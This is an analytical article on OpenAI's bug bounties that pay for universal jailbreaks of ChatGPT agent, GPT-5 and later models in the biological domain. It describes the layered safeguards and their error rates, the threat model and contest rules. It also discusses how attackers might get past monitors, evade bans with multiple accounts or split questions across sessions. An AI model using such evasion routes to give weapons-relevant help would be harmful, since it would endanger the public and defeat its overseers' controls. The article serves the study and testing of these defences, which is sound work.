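# OpenAI's Bio Bug Bounties for Universal Jailbreaks of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

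## What the bounties are and why OpenAI started them

OpenAI's bio bug bounties are contests for breaking the safeguards on its AI models. The company pays selected outside researchers who can get a model to give biological help that the model should withhold. It announced the first contest on 17 July 2025, the day it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can search the web, operate a browser and run code to finish long tasks by itself.

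OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions on a list about biological and chemical safety, starting from a new conversation. OpenAI has not published the questions. Only people it had vetted could try. In September 2025 the company made much the same offer for GPT-5, its next flagship model, and in 2026 it turned the contest into a continuing programme.

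### Jailbreaks, red teams and bug bounties

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to help anyway. Many jailbreaks work for one question but fail on the next, whereas a universal jailbreak works for all or nearly all the harmful questions in a domain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as an attack that succeeds across many prohibited requests "without needing to be redesigned for each one". (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.) OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects that anyone trying to cause mass harm would have to question a model for weeks or months, so a jailbreak that yields one answer would not help them much.

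OpenAI also concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots. It hopes to control how much time and effort an attacker must spend to find one.

Red teaming means looking for such weaknesses with the owner's permission. The term comes from security exercises. Heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* explains that the red team in these exercises tries to get round the defences in a simulated attack. Red teamers usually work for the developer or under contract to it.

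A bug bounty opens that work to outsiders and pays by result. Software companies have run them for decades. The company publishes what it will pay for, a finder reports a flaw privately, and the company checks the report, repairs the software and pays. OpenAI started an ordinary one in 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000, but it paid nothing for jailbreaks, as The Verge reported in *OpenAI offers bug bounty for ChatGPT*. Little more than two years later the company was offering more for one kind of jailbreak than the top of that first scale. (The ordinary bounty has grown too: according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, it now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.)

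Bug bounties, which come from software security, do not fit AI models perfectly. A conventional bug is in the code, and once a programmer fixes it, it usually stays fixed. A model learns to refuse requests through training, so there is no faulty line to correct, and a small change of wording may revive an attack that the developer thought it had stopped. It is also harder to decide what counts as a successful attack. A stolen password is easy to recognize, but someone with knowledge of biology has to judge whether a model's answer would really help an attacker. A fixed list of questions partly solves this problem because everyone attacks the same target.

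### The first model that OpenAI treated as High

OpenAI started the bounty alongside ChatGPT agent, the first release it treated as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. The framework is the company's policy for tracking AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. A model is High in this domain when it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place.

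OpenAI did so as a precaution. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the threshold. Its earlier models were already close, and OpenAI judged that the small improvements in each new model could add up to crossing it without any single test showing when that happened.

The test results look like those of a borderline case. OpenAI ran most of the tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models, though all of them, even the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's other models but fell short of the median expert, who scored 42%. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, found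 a clearer gain on work that was mostly searching the literature. It picked ten very hard questions that o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the model. They found that it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from other fields. Less experienced users would still need laboratory skill and judgement, and some of the model's errors could have set a semi-experienced person back by months. These findings make the precaution easy to understand, though they don't prove that a novice could have done serious damage with ChatGPT agent.

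GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. It is a system of several models, with a router that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats gpt-5-thinking as High on the same precautionary grounds. The contest announced the next month in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covered "GPT‑5 only" and did not distinguish between the models in the system. The reasoning models were presumably the target, since OpenAI describes biological monitoring of all traffic for those models.

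### The safeguards, layer by layer

A contestant has to get past several defences, and OpenAI set them out in the order in which a harmful request would meet them.

The first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI sorted biological content into three bands: help with weapons, which has hardly any legitimate use; detailed laboratory help that could serve either medicine or an attacker; and general scientific explanation. It trained the model to refuse everything in the weapons band and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. For GPT-5, it added "safe completions", a training method that rewards the most helpful answer within safe limits. This lets the model respond in general terms where an older one could only help fully or refuse.

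A small, fast classifier outside the model checks whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, the text goes to a second monitor, a reasoning model that determines which category of biological content an answer falls into and whether the user may see it. Both run on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, checking the user's messages, the model's calls to external tools and its final output.

In the last layer, automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, check conversations for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI can ban that person's account, tries to stop them from returning under another, and may notify the police in extreme cases. Before launch, OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from its own red teamers. Staff reviewed and banned the accounts of everyone who had been active.

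OpenAI published some error rates for the automated layers:

| Layer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Hard prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% of responses safe |
| Topic classifier | Telling biology from other subjects | Caught 96.0% of biology; 73.7% of its flags were correct |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult examples | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of its flags were correct |

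OpenAI tuned both monitors to catch as much as possible and accepted the resulting false alarms. On the difficult examples, more than a third of the reasoning monitor's flags were wrong, so some legitimate biologists will not have received answers they should have.

The model fails on about 12% of the hardest prompts, and the two monitors in sequence would miss about 20% of what reaches them. These rates can't be reliably multiplied to conclude that roughly 2% would get through everything, because they come from different test sets and the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. They do not in a universal jailbreak, where one wording gets past every layer for question after question. That is a good reason to have a determined human attacker test all the layers together, whatever their separate scores. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the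 monitors so that their weaknesses would be less likely to coincide.

A recent case shows the value of more than one layer. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early version of that model that rarely refused requests for help evading screening when its biology classifiers were switched off. The versions with full safeguards always refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

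OpenAI has changed the layers since 2025 but kept their basic order. GPT-5 was the first High model offered through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products. OpenAI therefore gave those companies a way to label their individual users, so that it could act against one user without cutting off the whole company. From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI has added classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes an answer. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it.

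### Why a contest after release

OpenAI had already tested these defences extensively before it released ChatGPT agent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked early versions over four rounds, with OpenAI patching between them, and found seven universal attacks. The institute had help that ordinary users would not get, including access to the monitors' reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven and acknowledged that others might be found after release.

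The bounty was one of OpenAI's responses to that possibility. Its stated goal was to test whether any reproducible, universal jailbreak worked against the released product, so that OpenAI could find and fix it quickly. Bounty reports go to the same repair team as jailbreaks that staff spot on social media or in ordinary traffic. Twelve days before testing began, OpenAI also listed the bounty among its reasons for judging the remaining risk low enough to release the model.

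### The rounds so far

| Announced | Model | Testing | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025; no end date given | 10 | $25,000 |
| 5 September 2025 | GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025; no end date given | 10 | $25,000 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex Desktop app only | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 on 9 July |
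| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 "and going forward" | Continuing | Not stated | $50,000 |

Applications for the GPT-5 round opened on 25 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), eleven days before the public call. Testing began about forty days after the model's release. GPT-5 had different refusal training from ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI used the same monitors for both and had not retested them for the new model.

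OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the list of questions and limited the contest to Codex Desktop, the company's application for its coding agent. Testing started sooner than before, five days after applications opened and in the week after the model came out. It ran for three months, according to the dates heise gives.

Before that round ended, OpenAI (2026) turned it into an ongoing private programme and doubled the prize. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until 27 July 2026, after which only GPT-5.6 remained.

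OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It has not publicly announced whether the programme covers either model. Its promise to cover "frontier models, starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward" suggests that it does, but OpenAI also said it would tell participating researchers about changes of scope, and they have signed non-disclosure agreements, so a change may not be public. At the end of October, the programme's public page still named only GPT-5.6. In the safeguards section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports jailbreak testing by its own automated attackers and by four private red-teaming organisations, but does not mention the bounty.

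## The claim about robustness that the bounties test

OpenAI's bounties pay for a jailbreak that works on question after question. OpenAI could instead have paid for any dangerous answer, or for a way to keep using ChatGPT after a ban. It chose this kind of jailbreak because of how it expects a biological attack to unfold.

### From weeks of questions to one jailbreak

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, how they would do it, and at which steps the system would help them. OpenAI developed one for ChatGPT agent with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, some of them from SecureBio. They considered what harm a highly capable model could lead to, which steps an attacker would have to get past, and which weaknesses in OpenAI's products the attacker might exploit to do so. They focused on scenarios that were plausible with current biology and AI, would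 do great harm, and gave AI a central role.

This left two routes. A model could help a novice obtain or make a known biological threat and use it, which is the danger that defines the High threshold. It could also help an expert make, modify or use one. The outside specialists pointed out the expert route, and OpenAI says it added safeguards against it too before launch.

The group then divided an attack with a known respiratory virus into a sequence of phases, listed dozens of techniques under them, and marked some steps as critical. A step is critical if an attacker can't do without it, several kinds of attacker (states, terrorist organizations, individuals) would have to take it, and AI would be central to completing it. An attacker who fails at such a step loses a lot of time or gives up.

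OpenAI's estimate that an attacker would need weeks or months with the model comes from this sequence. Someone with only single-use jailbreaks would have to find a new one for each question and could get caught during each search. A universal jailbreak removes that difficulty. OpenAI therefore calls preventing universal jailbreaks "the core area of focus for our work" in both 2025 system cards. OpenAI kept the same threat model for GPT-5 and refers readers to the earlier card.

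The contest is structured like the imagined attack. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI describes the contest as a "ladder" of several steps that a researcher must complete with a single jailbreak strategy.

Outsiders can't check the estimate of weeks or months. OpenAI has published the conclusion but not the steps behind it, for obvious reasons, and the estimate comes from experts' reasoning about attacks that have not happened. OpenAI acknowledges that the analysis is sensitive to its assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. It lists developments that could change the estimate, including more hostile relations between states, unexpectedly capable publicly available models, and changes in the number or regulation of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

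Biosecurity specialists have received the threat model well. Nikki Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls the long timescale a critical insight. Teran says OpenAI used it to look for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. This somewhat reverses OpenAI's priorities. The company aims first to stop each harmful answer from reaching the user, and looks for suspicious accounts as an additional measure. If detection came first, it would make more sense to offer a prize for evading a ban than for a jailbreak.

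### What OpenAI claims and what it concedes

OpenAI bases its case on three claims, worded the same way in both cards. Robustness is the claim that, with the safeguards in place, users cannot cause severe harm by the routes in the threat model. Enforcement is the claim that if the model gives harmful help and the monitors let it through, OpenAI will detect this and respond before the misuse leads to severe harm. Access control is the claim that OpenAI has further security measures to reduce the chance of someone stealing a helpful-only version of the model.

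The robustness claim, which sounds absolute on its own, is about severe harm rather than individual answers. It is therefore compatible with OpenAI's acknowledgment, later in each card, that someone may discover an unknown universal jailbreak after release. The claim could still be true if an attacker had a working jailbreak, provided that something stopped them in the weeks that followed.

OpenAI gives three reasons for thinking the remaining risk is small enough. Universal jailbreaks are hard to find. People who try to get dangerous biological content may lose their accounts, and in extreme cases OpenAI may report them to the police. Finally, the company expects to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks through its bounty and its repair programme and fix them.

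The argument is easier to test as a chain of probabilities. An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak, keep access to the model for long enough to use it, and finish before OpenAI closes the hole:

P(success) = P(finds one) × P(keeps access, having found one) × P(no repair in time, given both)

OpenAI doesn't estimate any of these probabilities. If each were one in ten, the attacker's chance would be one in a thousand, so several imperfect defences can look reassuring together. But the second and third probabilities are conditional on the attacker having succeeded at the earlier steps. A person skilled and patient enough to find a universal jailbreak is probably also better than most at avoiding a ban and keeping the discovery quiet.

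In OpenAI's argument, the bounty belongs to the last term. It gives honest researchers a reason to report jailbreaks so that OpenAI can fix them. This helps against an attacker only if a researcher finds, in time, the same weakness or one similar enough that the same fix covers both. If only attackers know about a jailbreak, no one will report it, and OpenAI has to notice it in ordinary traffic.

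A contest can also provide evidence about the first term, though OpenAI does not use it that way in the cards. OpenAI has better grounds for saying that universal jailbreaks are hard to find if skilled people search for months for a $25,000 prize and fail. If one of them succeeds in an afternoon, that suggests such jailbreaks are easy to find, which is a problem even if OpenAI fixes that one the next day.

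### What the Preparedness Framework asks for

OpenAI made these claims to meet its own standard. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) requires a model rated High to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

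OpenAI staff identify the plausible ways the harm could occur, choose safeguards against each, decide how to measure whether a safeguard works, and set a threshold it has to reach. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the report and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or ask for stronger safeguards or different terms of release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

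The framework also contains a list of claims that could justify a release, with examples of evidence for each. They are close to the claims in the system cards, but not identical:

| System cards, July and August 2025 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Examples of evidence in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users cannot cause severe harm by the known routes | Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model | Red teamers' success for a given outlay; how common jailbreaks were in earlier releases; results of public jailbreak bounties |
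| Enforcement: OpenAI detects harmful help and responds before severe harm | Usage monitoring: monitors stop or catch users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Accuracy of each monitor; time taken to patch a new jailbreak; how many accounts a red teamer can open undetected |
| Access control: security measures protect the helpful-only version from theft | Trust-based access: the people who gain access will not misuse it | Gradual release to wider groups, with a watch for abuse |

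The third row changes most. OpenAI could not realistically vouch for the intentions of everyone who uses ChatGPT, so in the cards it makes a claim about thieves instead of users. It does plan something like trust-based access for a small group of vetted scientists.

OpenAI has also broadened what it means by robustness. In the framework, monitors that block an answer come under usage monitoring, but in the cards OpenAI counts them towards robustness, along with the model's own training. The broader meaning suits the bounty better because a contestant has to get past both the model and the monitors.

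In the framework, bounty results are evidence of robustness and the speed of repairs is evidence about monitoring, so a bounty can supply both. The framework does not state how good the evidence has to be. The closest thing to a numerical standard in the public cards is for the topic classifier, which OpenAI tuned to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. The cards give no comparable figure for jailbreaks, such as how many expert hours it should take to find a universal one. A winning bounty submission also has no fixed consequence. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it commits to validating the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient.

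OpenAI announced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficient minimization means in practice. AI Lab Watch, which follows the safety practices of AI companies, approves of the kinds of misuse safeguard on the list. But its post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and finds it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examine which actions the document demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and conclude, as their title says, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The decision rules lend this conclusion some support, because OpenAI's leaders may accept any remaining risk and may decide without the advisory group. OpenAI presents the list of safeguards and tests as illustrative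 and says that many of the techniques need more research.

The April 2025 framework was still in force in the autumn of 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI used it to designate a model as Critical, the level above High, for the first time. The designation was for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had written that it would revise the framework and that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. The safeguards described in *Pacing model development* mainly concern models under development and how they behave, not users who want biological help.

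In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The newer document requires the company to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A universal jailbreak that OpenAI could not fix seems an obvious candidate for such a condition.

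The new document also sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This could weaken the case for focusing on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI derived its estimate of weeks or months from scenarios it picked partly for the scale of their harm, and a smaller attack might need less help from a model.

### Persistent attackers and new accounts

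OpenAI's case is most doubtful where it relies on bans and repairs to stop an attack after somebody finds a universal jailbreak. A person who loses one account can open another, and the jailbreak still works there.

Bans are therefore a better defence against people searching for a jailbreak than against people using one. People still searching fail often, and each failure may draw OpenAI's attention. Once they have a jailbreak that gets past the monitors, they give OpenAI less to notice. They can also spread their questions over several accounts, so that no single account contains weeks of persistent questioning.

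OpenAI anticipated this, and its list of weaknesses that an attacker might exploit includes using multiple accounts, taking over other people's accounts, and returning after a ban. For both models, it says that it takes measures against one person using several accounts. It does not describe these measures, and publishing the details would help the people they are meant to stop.

For GPT-5, OpenAI added controls on companies that use the model through its API. OpenAI may require payment or identity details before it grants full access. It can use the user labels to refuse all further requests from one person, or to hold back text for a flagged user until the monitor has checked it. It also screens the output of customers whose text it has agreed not to store.

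OpenAI further argues that searching for a jailbreak would expose the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards around GPT-5, and OpenAI said that an ordinary user developing it would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned. That is plausible for someone who does all the work on one account, but less convincing for someone who expects to lose accounts and has a supply of them.

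The framework contains the right test for this, which measures how many accounts a red teamer can create undetected on a given budget. OpenAI reports no result for it in either card. In the enforcement test that OpenAI did publish, staff banned every red teamer active over two days. This shows that reviewers act on the accounts in their queue. But OpenAI had fed the red teamers' traffic into the process, so the reviewers did not have to pick out a few attackers among the general public, and OpenAI does not mention any of them trying to return after being banned.

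OpenAI used one classification of biological content to train the model, build the monitors and identify accounts for human review, so all of these defences may miss a kind of dangerous request that falls outside it. Human specialists can notice what an automated system overlooked, but only if something brings the conversation to their attention.

In OpenAI's favour, the AI Lab Watch post argues that biological and cyber misuse are relatively low-stakes when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because the developer can withdraw a model that people are clearly misusing, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before anything large. The argument is weaker for biology than for cybercrime, because a biological attack could be the first misuse anyone notices. Under its own framework, OpenAI also tracks only dangers whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

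The bounty does little to show whether OpenAI can rely on bans, because participants work with OpenAI's permission and have to produce a jailbreak, not evade bans for two months while using it. Answering the question Teran considers perhaps the most critical, how quickly OpenAI can detect and stop a malicious user, would take a different exercise. But doubts about bans make the bounty more important, because the less reliable bans are, the more OpenAI's case depends on universal jailbreaks being hard to find.

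### Dangers outside the search for universal jailbreaks

Some ways of getting dangerous help don't require a universal jailbreak. A user could ask individually harmless questions in separate sessions and combine the answers, or ask for slightly more detail each time. No single answer has to break a rule, so a contest that pays for forbidden answers would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI acknowledges this possibility and considers the risk low, citing an experiment with novices. A first wave of experienced red teamers from outside biosafety checked the method. A contractor then recruited people with backgrounds in science and engineering but not in biology. Everyone in both waves spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources, the other with ChatGPT agent as well. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer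 questions about either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. Graders used a rubric that gave partial credit.

| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI planned the study to detect a large effect, defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6, which is a difference in average scores of 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the gain exceeded that benchmark and obtained p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values so close to 1 mean that the gains fell well below the benchmark, which is fairly good evidence against a large effect, but a smaller one remains possible. The abrin scores rose by 5.8 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation as estimated from the published intervals, and the data are consistent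 with a true gain of nearly 15 points.

Even so, the experiment doesn't match the threat very well. OpenAI's threat model has an attacker questioning the model for weeks or months, while the people in the study had an hour for each quiz. An hour is too short to show what someone could piece together over many sessions. OpenAI describes the exercise as an imperfect proxy that provides some additional reassurance. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gives the same answer to the same worry, but reports no new study of novices among that model's safeguard tests.

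OpenAI discusses other gaps more briefly. Experts disagree about which dual-use information a model should withhold, so OpenAI's policy may permit some risky material, though the company says it errs towards refusing too much. ChatGPT agent also shows users some of its work as it goes, and forbidden information could appear there briefly before the monitor blocks the final answer. OpenAI expects these glimpses to contain too little detail to do harm. Finally, the version for vetted scientists would give them detailed dual-use help while still refusing anything in the weapons category. Its safety depends on OpenAI's vetting and the customers' security, which a contest against the public product doesn't test.

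A more basic gap concerns the expert in OpenAI's threat model. A novice would need help throughout, but a trained biologist might be stuck at only one point. By OpenAI's definition, failure at a single critical step can delay or end an attack, so help with that step could be enough for the attack to proceed. The expert might therefore need only a jailbreak that works on one question and fails on the next, and a prize for universal jailbreaks gives researchers no reason to look for one. The relevant evidence comes from tests on individual prompts. On the hardest set, gpt-5-thinking responded safely 92.1% of the time without the monitors, compared with 87.9% for ChatGPT agent.

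## What counts as a winning jailbreak

To win the first contest, an entrant needed one universal jailbreaking prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions from a new chat. For GPT-5, the prompt also had to do this "without prompting moderation". Later rounds also changed the questions and the product.

| | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | GPT-5 (September 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 onwards (July 2026) |
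|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One | One | One | Not stated |
| Questions | Ten, on biology and chemistry | Ten, on biology and chemistry | Five, on biology | A "predefined biosafety challenge" |
| Clean chat | Required | Required | Required | Not stated |
| No moderation | Not mentioned | Required | Required | Not stated |
| Product | ChatGPT agent | Not stated | Codex Desktop | Not stated |

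The last column is nearly empty because OpenAI made the programme private in July 2026 and published few of its rules. OpenAI probably kept most of the earlier conditions, since it says the programme will "remain focused" on universal jailbreaks.

### One prompt, every question

A contestant who needs a new prompt for each question has a collection of ordinary jailbreaks, which in 2025 could earn only a smaller prize. The single-prompt condition also seems to rule out persuading the model over a long conversation and changing approach whenever it refuses. Such attacks are serious, and the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) use attackers that probe, adapt and escalate over many messages.

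The call for applications requires a single prompt, but the "ladder" in the ChatGPT agent card requires only a single strategy, and OpenAI kept the word "strategy" in the GPT-5.5 card. A strategy could be a method for writing a different prompt for each question. A reliable method of that kind might not count as a single prompt, but it would be just as useful to an attacker. The call presumably decides such cases, but it does not specify how much of the prompt may change between questions.

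A prompt that gets nine answers out of ten does not win, though OpenAI may give a smaller award at its discretion. This rule is stricter than OpenAI's usual definition of a universal jailbreak, which does not require success on every request. The stricter rule makes sense if each question stands for a step an attacker needs. Even then, an attacker with nine answers might find the tenth in the scientific literature or get it with a second jailbreak.

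A prompt could also win without being universal. Contestants presumably see the ten questions, since they have to ask them, and can adjust a prompt until it works on those ten, even if it fails on most other dangerous questions. OpenAI could catch this by trying each winning prompt on questions the contestant has never seen, but it has not said whether it does.

A single jailbreak can work on every question in a test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, it found a jailbreak that produced forbidden content on every malicious query OpenAI had provided. OpenAI says the jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. However, eliciting forbidden content is easier than getting a successful answer, and the institute did not have to fit its attack into one prompt.

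### Clean chats and moderation

Requiring a clean chat makes a result easy to check, because OpenAI's staff can enter the same prompt in a new conversation without recreating earlier messages. It also excludes jailbreaks that depend on earlier ones.

It is unclear whether a contestant can ask all ten questions in one clean chat that opens with the prompt or must start a new chat for each. In a single chat, one answer could make the model more willing to give the next, but more suspicious text would also build up for the monitors to detect. It is also unclear whether "clean" covers material outside the conversation. ChatGPT agent had no memory of earlier chats at launch, but it could read files and other data from a user's connected accounts. Codex usually works inside a folder of files.

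The moderation condition concerns the monitors, which can stop a contestant at the prompt, at a call to an outside tool or at the final answer. OpenAI probably means that the second monitor must not block anything or mark the content as dangerous. It can't mean that no monitor reacts at all, because the topic classifier flags nearly everything about biology, harmless or not, and nobody could realistically get ten answers past it.

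The new condition matters most in borderline cases, since an answer that the monitor blocked would hardly have counted as a success even in the first round. A first-round contestant could have argued that it was enough for forbidden material to appear briefly in ChatGPT agent's visible work, even if the monitor then blocked the final answer. A system might also let an answer through but flag the account for review. Excluding jailbreaks that trigger such a flag fits OpenAI's threat model, because an attacker who needs the model for weeks could not rely on them. However, contestants may be unable to see the flag, in which case only OpenAI can tell whether they have met the condition.

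Most of what testers found before GPT-5's release would have failed this condition. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields to attack the model through its API for ten days. Three of the 46 potential jailbreaks they reported contained specific, actionable information that OpenAI considered useful for developing a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three. On a public platform run by Gray Swan, a security company, other testers produced 277 good reports, which OpenAI sorted into six kinds. It reviewed ten examples of each and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute also found several ways to bypass the model's refusal training without making its answers worse, but the monitor flagged the output of all but one.

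Similarly, OpenAI reports that persistent experts could get past GPT-5.5's own safety training, and that the monitor identified the serious cases.

These findings justify the condition, since a jailbreak that the monitor stops is useless to an attacker. But they also show how much depends on the monitor. A contestant who defeats the model's training on all ten questions but is stopped by the monitor has shown that only one layer of protection is working, and the published terms guarantee no award for that finding.

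### Which product the result covers

The scope "GPT-5 only" was unclear because it did not separate the fast model from the reasoning models, whereas "ChatGPT agent only" named one product with one set of safeguards. If the fast model had weaker monitoring, a contestant whose question went there could have avoided moderation without beating the stronger monitors on the reasoning models. OpenAI also did not specify ChatGPT or the API, though it required applicants to have ChatGPT accounts, which suggests ChatGPT. The two have different safeguards. In the API, for instance, OpenAI may run the monitor while the model is writing and interrupt the answer.

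For GPT-5.5, OpenAI accepted only jailbreaks that worked in Codex Desktop, and it did not explain why. For GPT-5.6, it went back to naming a model without a product. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. All three have the usual two monitors, but only Sol and Terra have the new classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI trains those classifiers separately for each model.

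Whether a winning prompt would work on other products depends on which safeguards it defeats and whether those products share them. The UK AI Security Institute's seven universal attacks suggest that a prompt can carry over. The institute began its work on o3, with an earlier version of the safeguards, and OpenAI says the attacks also worked in early versions of ChatGPT agent. A winning prompt from the ChatGPT agent round might also have worked on GPT-5, which had new refusal training but the same monitors.

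A prompt that beat Luna would be weaker evidence about Sol, because it would still have to get past Sol's additional classifiers. The two models' own training is about equally strong, with safe responses to 94.6% and 94.3% of the most severe biology test prompts.

The GPT-5.5 round could reveal a weakness that affected many products, but it could not show that any product except Codex Desktop was safe. Even if nobody wins in Codex Desktop, the same model may still be vulnerable in ChatGPT or the API, and an attacker can use whichever product is weakest. OpenAI's rules for restricting or banning accounts also vary by product.

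### What OpenAI leaves open

OpenAI has good reason to keep the questions secret. A public list would show attackers which information it considers most dangerous, and OpenAI would have to replace the questions before the next round. But the secrecy also means outsiders can't judge how hard the questions are or how well they represent the steps to making a weapon. Nor do outsiders know whether OpenAI wrote five new questions for GPT-5.5 or kept half of the old ones, though it did stop mentioning chemistry.

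The published terms also don't explain what it means to answer a question "successfully". In the API test of GPT-5, a lenient judge would have accepted most of the 46 reports because they contained some forbidden biological content, but a strict judge would have accepted only three.

FAR.AI, a safety research organization, spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 and found a possible way past the monitors, but it made the model's answers substantially worse. Whether such a jailbreak counts as a win may depend on whether the judge accepts any forbidden answer or requires one an attacker could use.

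OpenAI also doesn't say who judges the submissions. In its private tests, it has used specialists as well as rubrics that list what a complete answer contains. It may do the same for the bounty and explain the process privately to participants. The only clue in the public terms is that the main prize goes to the first "true" universal jailbreak, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

The last gap is whether contestants may try again when a prompt fails. Simple arithmetic shows that this can change the difficulty of the contest more than halving the number of questions would.

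### Ten questions, five questions and retries

Suppose a prompt gets an answer to any one question with probability p, and that success on one question has no effect on the others. The chance of clearing n questions is then p multiplied by itself n times:

P(clears n questions) = pⁿ

If the contestant may try each question up to r times and needs only one success, p is replaced by the chance that at least one try works:

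P(clears n questions) = [1 − (1 − p)ʳ]ⁿ

| Chance of success per try | Tries per question | Clears ten questions | Clears five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 59% |
| 70% | 1 | 2.8% | 17% |
| 70% | 3 | 76% | 87% |

A jailbreak prompt that works nine times out of ten would probably fail the ten-question challenge on the first attempt. One that works seven times out of ten has almost no chance on the first attempt, but would probably win with three tries per question.

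With ten questions and one try at each, a prompt has to work about 93% of the time on each question to have an even chance of winning. Cutting the list to five questions lowers the required rate to 87%. Keeping all ten but allowing three tries at each lowers it to 59%.

Banning retries of single questions would not stop an unreliable prompt from winning if contestants could restart the whole list. A prompt that succeeds on each question 70% of the time would clear all ten in only 2.8% of runs, but it would have a slightly better than even chance of doing so at least once in 25 runs. Those 25 runs would take about 80 messages if the contestant ended each one at the first failure.

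Results on real questions are not independent, however. They may all depend on the same thing, such as whether the monitor flags the prompt's wording. If a prompt always succeeds or fails on all ten questions together, and it works 90% of the time, it will get all ten answered 90% of the time, and a shorter list would not raise that rate.

Questions can also differ in difficulty. Suppose a prompt works 99% of the time on nine questions and 10% of the time on the last. Its average is still about 90%, but its chance of working on all ten in one attempt is only 9%. If OpenAI cut this list to five, the effect would depend mostly on whether the hard question was removed. The chance would rise to 95% without that question but stay below 10% with it.

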